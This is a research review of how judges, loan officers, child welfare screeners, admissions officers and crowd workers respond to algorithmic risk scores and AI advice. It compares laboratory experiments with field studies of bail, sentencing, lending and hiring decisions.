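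Most crowd experiments on crime ask participants to make a prediction instead of choosing a sentence. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, measured how much the two can differ. They asked 531 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether people sentenced in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. The state's records also include the sentences, so they could compare the workers' predictions with the judges' decisions. The difference between predictions and sentences is clearest for drug offenses.

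| | Misdemeanors | Felonies |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders whom judges incarcerated | 21% | 68% |
| Offenders rearrested within three years | 45% | 47% |
| Offenders whom crowd workers expected to be rearrested | 59% | 66% |

Judges incarcerated felony offenders more than three times as often as misdemeanor offenders, although the two groups were rearrested at nearly the same rate. Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines, which are based mainly on the gravity of the offense and the offender's record, explain much of this difference. Across all offenses, each additional level of gravity was associated with 63% higher odds of incarceration among offenders with similar records, but only 5% higher odds that a crowd worker would predict rearrest.

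Fogliato and colleagues would not be surprised if judges made about the same predictions as the crowd. They see a larger obstacle, which is that risk is only one of the things a judge considers. Even if a risk score lowered a judge's estimate from 60% to 40%, the sentence might stay the same because the crime was serious. This argument applies most strongly to sentencing. At a bail hearing, the chance that the defendant will miss trial or commit a crime is closer to the main issue, so researchers may learn more from predictions.

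### How carefully crowd workers read

A common objection to crowd studies is that participants don't try hard. Of the 1,438 workers who started Fogliato and colleagues' survey, about 900 failed a check that they were reading the profiles. Those who passed all the checks averaged 15 seconds per assessment, and half of the assessments took 10 seconds or less. The loan specialists averaged about 43 seconds per application with the 50% cutoff. The two groups assessed different material and answered slightly different questions, but such a large gap suggests that the specialists read more closely.

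But haste does not seem to explain the crowd workers' results. The main findings held when Fogliato and colleagues left out the quick answers. Workers who took longer over the whole survey were only slightly more accurate, and most of that difference came from a few very fast workers who did badly.

Professionals may differ from crowd workers in how they turn an estimate into a decision. Both experiments paid the same for either kind of right answer, which made 50% the best threshold for deciding. Only about a third of the crowd workers always kept to it, while most of the loan specialists' approvals and rejections divided cleanly there. If this difference comes from professional practice, a yes-or-no answer is a better guide to what a loan officer believes than to what a crowd worker believes. The difference could also come from the task, since crowd workers may have been reluctant to predict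 that a dangerous person was safe.

Results can also change even when participants come from the same website and do nearly the same task. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiments, risk scores raised estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones, and people who answered before seeing the score made more accurate final estimates. Fogliato and colleagues found neither effect. People who answered first did end up closer to the AI's estimate, at an average distance of 13.3 percentage points, compared with 16.1 for those who saw it from the start. Anchoring predicts the opposite, because a number people see before forming an opinion should pull their answers toward it.

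It is unclear why the experiments disagree. Fogliato and colleagues used cases of convicted offenders instead of defendants awaiting trial, included race in their model, and gave participants feedback on the first 14 cases. Any of these differences could be the reason, as could chance. Researchers need to know why the racial effect appeared in one crowd study and not in another before they ask whether it would appear among judges.

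Workers who answered before seeing the AI's estimate then moved an average of 37% of the way toward it, the same figure as in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis. The exact match is partly luck, but it suggests that people also discount advice on tasks other than guessing dates and weights.

Other results vary a lot even between crowd studies, so crowd studies are better for finding effects that might also occur in a court, such as a change in how people weigh risk, than for estimating how large those effects would be.

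### Language models as stand-in participants

If crowd workers can stand in for judges, a language model might be able to replace the workers at even lower cost. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo about the 1,000 defendants in Dressel and Farid's study, using the question that the original workers had answered. Companies have since replaced all three models with more capable ones.

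The models agreed with the workers' majority vote much more often than with COMPAS, but they did not reproduce the workers' answers well. About 48% of the defendants had reoffended, and the workers' majority vote predicted reoffending at close to that rate. All three models predicted it too often, and among racial groups the excess was largest for Hispanic defendants. Researchers who used these models as participants would have concluded that people greatly overestimate this risk, but the workers' answers do not show this.

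The models also reacted to changes that should not matter. Adding a photograph changed their predictions, apparently regardless of what it showed. Mallari and colleagues suspect that the presence of any image put the models into a different mode. In some cases, telling the models to ignore race and other protected characteristics made them predict reoffending far less often.

Even a model that matched the majority would not reproduce the variation between people, which reliance research needs. The original workers differed widely in accuracy, whereas Llama gave identical answers in all three runs of the basic task. Mallari and colleagues had set the models to vary as little as possible. Other settings would produce more variation, but it would be random and would not reflect differences in experience, attention or caution.

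The study also did not test whether models use advice as people do. The models became more accurate when the prompt included COMPAS scores or human judgments, and were sometimes more accurate than people. To show that a model can replace participants, researchers would have to give people and models the same first answers and the same advice, and compare how often each switched. Newer models might do better or worse on such a test, because a more capable model won't necessarily reproduce people's mistakes.

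### Guessing the AI's answer or making the decision

Researchers sometimes ask participants to predict what an AI will decide, rather than make the decision themselves, to check whether an explanation has taught them how the AI works. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from these prediction tasks carry over to real use, where people make the decision.

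Both tasks used the same 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations showed four similar meals for half of the meals and listed the ingredients it had recognized for the other half. In one experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and guessed the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them received both the AI's advice and its explanations.

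| | Guessing the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that more people trusted | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that more people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

Having people judge the meals themselves, instead of doing the guessing task, reversed which explanation they trusted and preferred. It also revealed a difference in performance that did not appear in the guessing task. Seeing similar meals helped people reject wrong advice, perhaps because a picture of sweet potato fries next to one of churros makes it obvious that the AI confused the two. But people who judged the meals themselves trusted the other explanation more, so a researcher who chose an explanation by its trust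 ratings would have picked the one that led to more over-reliance.

Buçinca and colleagues think the reversal is due to effort. People who had to guess the AI's answer had to study the explanation, and they liked the one that took less thought. People who judge the meal can skip the explanation and accept the advice. A list of ingredients may then make the AI look competent without prompting anyone to check its advice. In a third study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, like the people who had guessed. Talking through each decision may have made them pay attention to the explanations too.

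The effort account is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how closely people read. They also ran the two tasks as separate experiments with different pay, so the groups differed in more than the question. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results. For loan and bail tasks, a shared topic is therefore weak evidence that two experiments are comparable, because people may use the AI quite differently depending on the question.

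### From defendants to loans, and beyond

Green and Chen's 2019 comparison of ways to present a risk score provides more encouraging evidence that results transfer between tasks. The effects of the five conditions with advice had a correlation of 0.96 between the defendant and loan settings, so a form of advice that helped people judge defendants also tended to help them judge borrowers.

The correlation comes from only five conditions, so a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to almost 1. Feedback also removed much of the benefit of the advice in both settings, and one condition that does badly in both can raise a correlation considerably. The two tasks were also similar, sharing the website that supplied the participants, the payment rule and the answer scale. The correlation is therefore evidence that results transfer between similar tasks, but little evidence that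 they transfer to a task such as reading an X-ray.

The similarity between the results for defendants and loans also concerns only how the conditions compare. When the same researchers later asked people for decisions, seeing risk scores changed how people acted on risk, but the change differed between defendants and loans. A bank might therefore learn something from an experiment on defendants about which display helps people estimate risk, but it could not use that experiment to predict how many applicants its staff would reject.

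*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), compares the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together across 106 experiments. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed more promise. The combination tended to outperform both people and AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

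Approve-or-reject tasks are decision tasks, and the AI is usually more accurate than the person. The meta-analysis would therefore predict a loss, and the loan specialists' results fit that prediction. The prediction would be different for a job where people know more than the AI. However, the comparison between groups of experiments is observational. Studies in which people were better than the AI may also have had different participants, subject matter or AI systems. All of the studies also predate today's models.

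### Why tasks are hard to compare

To judge whether a result should transfer from one task to another, researchers need some way of saying how similar the tasks are. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, proposed comparing them by complexity. They adapted a scheme that Robert Wood had developed for tasks in general and applied it to 127 papers from 2019 to 2022. It has three parts:

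- **Component complexity** is the number of separate pieces of information a person has to take in, including the AI's advice and any explanation of it.
- **Coordinative complexity** is the number of steps, with each new case counted as a step.
- **Dynamic complexity** is the amount by which the information or the steps can change during the task, for example because people may choose whether to see the advice.

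By this count, the loan profile that He and colleagues used in 2025 has at least 12 pieces of information: the 11 facts and the verdict. Salimzadeh and colleagues class anything above nine as high, based on research into how much people can hold in short-term memory. The average task had about seven.

Tasks on the same subject differed greatly. Five tasks about reoffending had between 8 and 132 pieces of information and between 10 and 200 steps. The task with 132 pieces also covered loans and used scatter plots to show relationships between facts. If people relied on AI more in one of these experiments than in another, the reason could be the length of the profile or session rather than the subject.

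Some evidence suggests that such differences matter. Salimzadeh and colleagues cite one experiment in which people and AI together did worse as the number of facts grew, and another in which longer profiles made the AI's errors harder to notice. A third found no effect on performance, because participants learned as they went. Very few of the 127 papers described a task designed with complexity in mind.

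The scheme leaves out much that could affect whether results transfer. It counts a table and an intricate chart as equally easy to read, and it does not measure stakes or expertise. The count can help show that two tasks differ, but tasks with equal scores may still have little in common. For example, one task about clinical decisions for children had the same component complexity as a task about nutrition, though only the first requires professional knowledge.

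### What a simple task gains and loses

One argument for simple tasks is that they make cause and effect easier to establish. Dreyfuss and Hoong could attribute the improvement to the 50% cutoff because they randomly chose which applications each specialist saw with it. When a court introduces a risk score, it may change its bail rules in the same month, and then it is hard to tell which change affected the judges. Experiments also let researchers show people an AI that is wrong half the time without anyone losing a loan.

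Crowd experiments are also cheaper. Fogliato and colleagues paid each worker at most $6.50, while the loan specialists received up to $40 before bonuses. A bank choosing among six ways to display a score can use a crowd experiment to find out cheaply which ones confuse people. If an explanation makes careful lay readers accept more wrong advice, the bank has good reason to test it further before giving it to staff.

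The simplification removes things that could improve or worsen how people use the advice. Expertise may help a judge notice an implausible score, or make the judge too confident to consider the score. Fogliato and colleagues suspect that judges overestimate their own ability to predict and might rely less on a risk score than the crowd did. Information from outside the profile gives professionals a good reason to overrule the AI, but they can also misuse that information.

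The effect of responsibility is just as hard to predict. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe American mortgage lenders who use automated recommendations but remain liable if they sell a loan that breaks the rules, even when the software recommended approval. That liability could make underwriters check more carefully, but it could also make them more inclined to follow the recommendation, because a mistake may be harder to explain if they overruled the software. Since nobody knows which influence is stronger, researchers cannot estimate reliance at a bank by adjusting a result from crowd workers up or down.

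Researchers could study the effects of experience, private information and responsibility separately. For example, they could give crowd workers and loan officers the same applications, and show half of each group documents that the AI had not received. They could then measure the effect of experience by comparing the two groups, and the effect of private information by comparing participants within each group who did and did not see the documents. Responsibility is harder to reproduce, and studying it mainly requires looking at decisions on real cases.

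### What a general claim requires

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments that randomly give some people access to an AI. It recommends that researchers, before claiming that a result applies more widely, report which people, tasks, settings and AI systems they want to draw conclusions about, how the sample differs from that target, and where readers should not apply the result. It also recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task, setting and AI system, and repeating it with other people or systems before extending the claim.

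It also provides a template for stating a result with its limits. For the loan specialists, the statement could read roughly as follows: among 149 American loan specialists judging shortened applications in an online session, a message with a 50% cutoff raised the share of right decisions by 4 percentage points compared with the exact estimate (95% confidence interval about 0.7 to 7.3 points). "Simplified scores improve lending" omits nearly all of these details. It also omits that the specialists' bonus treated a default and a refused good borrower as equally costly.

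The same paper recommends that new claims about AI meet a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The 4-point difference has a p-value of about 0.02, so by this standard it is only suggestive. The 6-point advantage over no advice meets the standard. Many findings about reliance come from smaller samples, and a result that may be due to chance is less likely to hold with other people or on other tasks.

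These guidelines are a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. Following them would also make experiments more expensive, when their main attraction is that they are cheap. A cheaper first step would be for researchers to name the participants and the task whenever they state a finding. For example, they could replace "people over-rely on AI" with "crowd workers followed most of the wrong verdicts on ten loan profiles".

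## What judges, loan officers and caseworkers do with AI advice

A judge decides each bail hearing once, so if a risk score is in the file, nobody can see what the judge would have done without it. Researchers who study real decisions therefore look for cases where the advice differed for a reason unrelated to the person concerned, such as a random draw or a rule that took effect on a certain date. They have found such cases in courts, at lenders and in a university admissions office.

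### A randomized trial at bail hearings

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at an arrested person's first hearing whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which needs no deposit. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal record to rate three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

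Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed a trial that randomized whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Their interim data cover 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the full trial's cases. The judge went against the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually by being more lenient. Seeing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with its recommendation by about 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.7 to 9.5).

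The display therefore removed fewer than one in five disagreements. In He and colleagues' 2025 loan task, participants who saw only a verdict switched to it in 31% of disagreements. The comparison is rough, partly because the same judge decided cases with and without the PSA. Like Green and Chen's participants, the judge may have learned from earlier scores and applied that learning to cases without one, which would make the measured effect too small. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume this did not happen, and they used only first arrests to make the assumption more plausible.

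It is harder to tell whether the recommendations improved the judge's decisions. Because of selective labels, researchers cannot observe how people who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomization helps because both groups of cases should contain about the same number of people who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. Call this number N, and suppose there are 1,000 people in each group:

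| | PSA hidden | PSA shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (wrong release) | 160 | 140 | −20 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 540 | 520 | −20 |
| Cash bail, but would have committed no crime (unnecessary bail) | N − 540 | N − 520 | +20 |
| All mistakes | N − 380 | N − 380 | 0 |

Because N is unknown, we can't tell how many mistakes the judge made in either group. But N is the same in both columns, so it cancels out when we subtract one from the other. In this invented example, the PSA prevented 20 wrong releases and caused 20 unnecessary bail orders. The method works only if the PSA affects people solely through the judge's decision. A judge who told defendants their score might break this condition, because hearing the score could change how defendants behave.

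In the real data, showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change the total number of mistakes or the number of either kind. The judge also did not reliably override wrong recommendations. This fits Green and Chen's 2021 experiment, in which a risk score raised the accuracy of lay people's decisions about defendants by less than two percentage points.

### The judge compared with the score alone

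Nobody in the trial followed the PSA every time, but the data still allow a partial comparison. When the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge accepted a signature bond, the person's later behavior showed whether the PSA or the judge was right. The outcome is missing only when the judge imposed bail against the PSA's advice, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had in those cases.

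Even with this uncertainty, following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge ordered. The difference in wrong releases was generally not significant. A county that considers unnecessary bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrong release should prefer the judge. Below that ratio the results are inconclusive, but at no ratio did they favor the PSA.

This result is unusual, because participants in approve-or-reject tasks usually do worse than the AI. The judge may have learned something useful at the hearing. How mistakes are counted also matters. Only about 25% of the people in the data committed a recorded new crime, and lenient decisions are right more often in such a group, as they were when Lin and colleagues asked about rare outcomes. The formula behind the recommendation also reflects a policy on how much risk to accept, so some of the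 PSA's extra mistakes may come from a strict policy rather than poor predictions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose between bail and release. Llama 3 would have ordered unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge in every group of defendants they examined. Mallari and colleagues found that three language models from 2024 predicted reoffending too often. Today's models are far more capable, so neither result is a good guide to how they would decide such cases.

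Finally, the researchers looked for cases in which showing the PSA would help. The best rule they found was to show it only when all three risks were high. Even that rule would have reduced the share of mistaken decisions by only about one percentage point.

### Leniency toward young defendants

A judge can believe a risk score is accurate and still have good reason not to follow it. Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but found no detectable improvement in public safety or incarceration rates.

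In a 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac isolated the score's effect on sentencing by comparing people who scored just below a cutoff with otherwise similar people just above it. Only those below the cutoff received a recommendation for an alternative to incarceration. They were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

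Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing changes in sentencing for people covered by the new scores with changes for people not covered. Incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same overall because shorter sentences for people with low scores offset longer ones for people with high scores. They found no robust evidence that this shift reduced reoffending.

Age explained much of this. Young people reoffend more often, so they receive high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people seem less to blame. The table compares young defendants' actual outcomes, relative to those of older defendants, with the outcomes in a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations.

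| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | Actual | Judges always follow recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

A researcher who graded these judges on how well they predicted reoffending would count much of their leniency as under-reliance. That would be a mistake if the judges knew the risk and considered a long sentence unjust. The result supports Fogliato and colleagues' argument that risk is only one of the things a sentencing judge considers. It also complicates Green and Chen's finding that a score can change how people weigh risk against other goals, because Virginia's judges largely kept a goal that conflicted with the score.

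Stevenson and Doleac tested two other explanations for the lack of a drop in reoffending. One was that prison makes high-risk people more likely to offend later, but they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years. The other was that the score was too weak a predictor. Both the state's score and one they built explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although both could sort many defendants by risk.

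Racial gaps in sentencing did not measurably change across the state, but they widened in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green and Chen found a similar racial difference among lay people in 2019, but Fogliato and colleagues did not.

### Recommendations and blame

Judges may face public anger if they release someone who then commits a violent crime, but they are unlikely to face it for jailing someone harmless, because nobody finds out that the person would have committed no crime if released. A recommendation to release could therefore affect a judge's decision even if it contains no new information about the defendant.

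A change in Kentucky's bail system made it possible to test whether advice affects judges' decisions only by improving their predictions. Under a scoring system introduced in March 2011, defendants with 0 to 5 points were low risk, those with 6 to 13 moderate and those with 14 to 24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In June 2011, judges also began to receive a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. They already had the risk information, so the recommendation should have changed nothing if advice worked only by improving predictions.

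Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff. If 30 out of 100 defendants would otherwise have avoided money bail, the recommendation would raise this to between 39 and 42. Judges see a different risk label ("moderate" or "high") as well as a different recommendation on each side of the cutoff. To separate the two effects, Albright subtracted the difference in decisions at the cutoff before June 2011.

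Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame if a release went badly, because part of it would fall on the legislature that had set the policy. Judges may also have complied because they saw the recommendation as official policy, and it is hard to distinguish the two reasons by looking only at their decisions. Neither reason applies to an anonymous crowd worker judging old cases, so experiments that show participants a bare verdict may underestimate the effect the same verdict would have in court.

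Fear of blame might also explain a result in Virginia. The state introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only justify longer sentences for those at high risk, yet sentences for sex offenders became shorter overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient. In interviews, many judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

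This protection may matter more in some places than in others. Albright's 2024 version reports that Black defendants benefited less from Kentucky's recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants responded less to it. This kind of disparity arises from differences between courts, so an experiment that gives every participant the same mix of defendants would miss it.

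### Which judges gain by overriding

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) measures how well individual bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city override an algorithm. The judges see a risk score and a recommendation, and chance largely determines which judge gets which defendant. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime.

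A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is risky may still override its recommendation to release more people than it would, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 70% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 70% with the lowest risk scores. The judge's overrides help if the defendants the judge releases miss court or are rearrested less often than those the algorithm would release.

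Some people whom the algorithm would have released stayed in jail, so their outcomes are missing. The researchers estimated them by comparing judges. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants and 10% miss court or face a new arrest, while another releases 90% and 11% do. Because the two judges receive similar defendants, this trend suggests about 12% if everyone with a low score were released. This estimate assumes that the trend continues beyond any judge's release rate, though the results held up under other ways of extending it.

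Overriding the algorithm made decisions worse for 90% of the judges. According to Angelova and colleagues' 2022 version, nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to override. On average, overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and generally reduced the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

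The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar files. They had similar years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference in their performance seems to come from information outside the file. To test this, Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered was useful. The other judges did worse than the model of theirs, which suggests that they mostly added noise.

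These results support Guo and colleagues' conclusion, from reanalyzing laboratory experiments, that people often lose more by overriding the wrong cases than by overriding too often or too rarely. They also show the limits of the argument that a person may notice something the algorithm missed. Every judge in the city had access to information outside the file, but only one in ten used it well enough to beat the algorithm.

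This result and the one from Dane County, where the judge ordered less unnecessary bail than the PSA recommended, can both be true. The Dane County comparison allowed the PSA to be stricter than the judge, while Angelova and colleagues compared algorithm and judge at the same release rate. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge and still make more mistakes if its recommendations are too strict. The courts also used different scores, and the judge in Dane County may have been one of the better ones.

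### What loan officers learn from an interview

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese lender whose AI handled every small-business loan by itself from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought back loan officers, partly because a new cap on interest rates meant it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk.

The AI now reviews more than 20,000 pieces of information about each applicant and recommends approval or rejection, a loan amount, an interest rate and a term. The company randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who usually meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application. The officer then makes the final decision and records the reasons.

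Chen and colleagues analyzed 18,490 loans that 24 officers had approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting about 61% of them. The officers approved larger loans, at lower interest rates and for longer terms, than the AI suggested. The average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's recommendations. But the officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

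The table shows when officers did better or worse. A figure of +0.5 means their changes added half a yuan more profit per 100 yuan lent than they did on other loans.

| Circumstances of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.5 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.4 |
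| Officer wrote unusually long comments | 25% | +0.4 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | 5% | −1.0 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41% | −0.7 |
| Borrower also had loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.5 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −0.5 |
| Officer decided during the busiest hours of the day | 26% | −0.2 |

The positive results involve facts that an officer can learn by talking to someone. One officer recorded that the borrower's son might help with repayments. The AI's data may show a lawsuit, but the applicant can explain when it is likely to end. Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists could not add such facts because they saw only the application. However, an officer's confidence does not show whether they have such information. One of the Chinese officers said that more than ten years of experience gave them better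 judgment than the model.

Chen and colleagues interpret the figures for borrowers with other loans and for repeated document requests as signs of algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to use an algorithm even when it is better. This is uncertain, because a borrower with several debts is a difficult case whatever the officer thinks of AI, and an officer who asks to see a business permit again may just be careful. Chen and colleagues did not randomly assign these features to loans, so the table shows where officers did well or badly but cannot prove why.

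The average gain is also less certain than it appears, because nobody knows what would have happened under the AI's terms. Chen and colleagues assumed that each borrower would have been just as likely to default under those terms and would have borrowed less in proportion to the AI's lower limit. Officers approved about 27% more credit than the AI suggested and earned about 9% more profit, so much of their advantage may come from lending more.

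Lending more was also unusually safe at this company. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates, so it nearly always recovers at least the amount it lent. An AI that rejects risky borrowers will look too cautious in these conditions. A bank that loses most of a loan when the borrower defaults could get the opposite result from the same overrides.

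Chen and colleagues summarize an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2020) that avoids some of these problems. The lenders were businesses that let customers pay later and used an automated system to decide how much credit to give. Half of them received more freedom to depart from the system's recommendations, and on average that half reduced their credit risk more than the others. The benefit was greatest for private companies without social media accounts, about which the system presumably had less information.

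More freedom does not always improve decisions. Chen and colleagues also describe a study of car loans by Jansen and colleagues (2025), in which automated decisions were better than human ones. The underwriters had an incentive to offer loans too cheaply to win business, and they handled complicated applications less well. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* adds that loan officers use only a few of the useful facts in a file, but that striking ones, such as a large jump in cash flow, prompt them to ask further questions. Research on whether officers can beat an AI given the same file leaves out this follow-up.

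### When the AI's reasons conflict

Loan staff can get information from an interview that the AI lacks, but they may also find a clue in the AI's explanation. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm. The experiment varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. In all four conditions, people and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone.

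Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose reasons seemed to contradict each other, such as a recommendation to reject an applicant when most of the facts the algorithm highlighted were favorable. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu of Arizona State University reports that seeing the reasons hardly changed how often people disagreed with the algorithm, but helped them choose better cases to override. They mainly approved good applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected, without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted.

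Lu concludes that the algorithm was already very accurate, so accepting its advice was usually right, and evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. That conclusion is narrower than the one in the university's article, which presents the study as a case for questioning AI.

This result differs from that of He and colleagues' 2025 experiment, in which every kind of explanation made participants more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong. Wang, Zhang and Lu's evaluators may have known enough about lending to notice when the reasons given were inconsistent. The algorithms may also have made different kinds of mistakes. An explanation can expose a mistake that comes from conflicting evidence, but it will make a mistake look reasonable if all the evidence supports the wrong answer.

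### Miscalculated scores in child welfare

Call screeners at child welfare hotlines decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect an agency should investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied screeners whose software had miscalculated some of the risk scores it displayed. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*.

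The hotline study involved a different kind of error from Green and Chen's 2019 study, so its result may not conflict with their finding that lay people generally did not rely more on a risk score when it was more accurate. A miscalculated score may clash with the facts in front of the screener, for example by being low for a family with a long history of serious reports. Green and Chen counted a score as inaccurate if it was far from what later happened, even when nothing in the profile could have warned the participant. The hotline study is therefore good evidence that professionals can catch faulty calculations, but weak evidence that they can catch ordinary wrong predictions.

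Cheng and colleagues (2022) later studied racial gaps in the decisions of call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Lee and colleagues report that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, and that the screeners reduced it to 9%. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges' uneven response to a recommendation widened a racial gap. The smaller gap in Allegheny County does not by itself show that the screeners made more accurate decisions, since accuracy also depends on which children were in danger.

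### Job candidates and college applicants

The best-known field study of hiring managers is Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018). As Angelova and colleagues summarize it, managers who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations ended up with worse hires. This matches the result for most bail judges. However, Angelova and colleagues point out that the study could not measure how much overrides changed the accuracy of decisions, or how much managers differed from each other relative to the algorithm.

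Overconfidence may be one reason managers don't hand decisions to algorithms. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024) that included 754 managers. Telling them how well they had performed at hiring increased the share who handed the decision to an algorithm from 34% to 50%. Managers outside an experiment seldom get such feedback, because they never learn how the candidates they rejected would have performed.

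In a newer and much larger experiment, Lee and colleagues worked with a selective American university during its 2022 admissions. They trained two models on slightly different sets of past applicants, and each model rated every new applicant from 1 to 10 by predicted chance of admission. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different ratings to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the admissions officers saw one of the two ratings, chosen at random. The researchers could therefore test the effect of a higher rating without deliberately giving anyone a rating from a worse model.

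Applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher of the two ratings. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so the true effect could be zero. It could also be one point, which would raise these applicants' chances by a quarter, since only about 4% of them were admitted. Where the models disagreed, their ratings differed by only about two steps on average.

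The effect of seeing the higher rating varied erratically with the size of the difference between the two models' ratings. If officers had been anchoring on the rating, larger differences should have had larger effects. Among applicants whom the first model rated three steps higher than the second, the university admitted 5.3% when officers saw the higher rating and 1.6% when they saw the lower one. (The paper's table lists this difference in admission rates as negative, although the rates themselves show it was positive.) When the ratings differed by four steps, the university admitted 1.8% with the higher rating shown and 4.6% with the lower.

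Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether officers largely ignored the ratings or used them but disregarded small differences. The university presented the ratings as a rough guide to which applications needed attention, with no recommendation to admit or reject. Officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and were trying to build a varied class rather than predict a single outcome. A crowd worker with a short profile and an explicit verdict has much less reason to look beyond the AI's advice, so the small effect in this study does not mean that laboratory results on anchoring are wrong.

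### Habits that change over months

A participant in an approve-or-reject task may assess ten or fifty people in one sitting, while a judge can use the same risk score for years and gradually change how much attention to pay to it. Judges in Virginia appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges did not find them useful. A study of only the first few months could have overestimated the scores' lasting effect.

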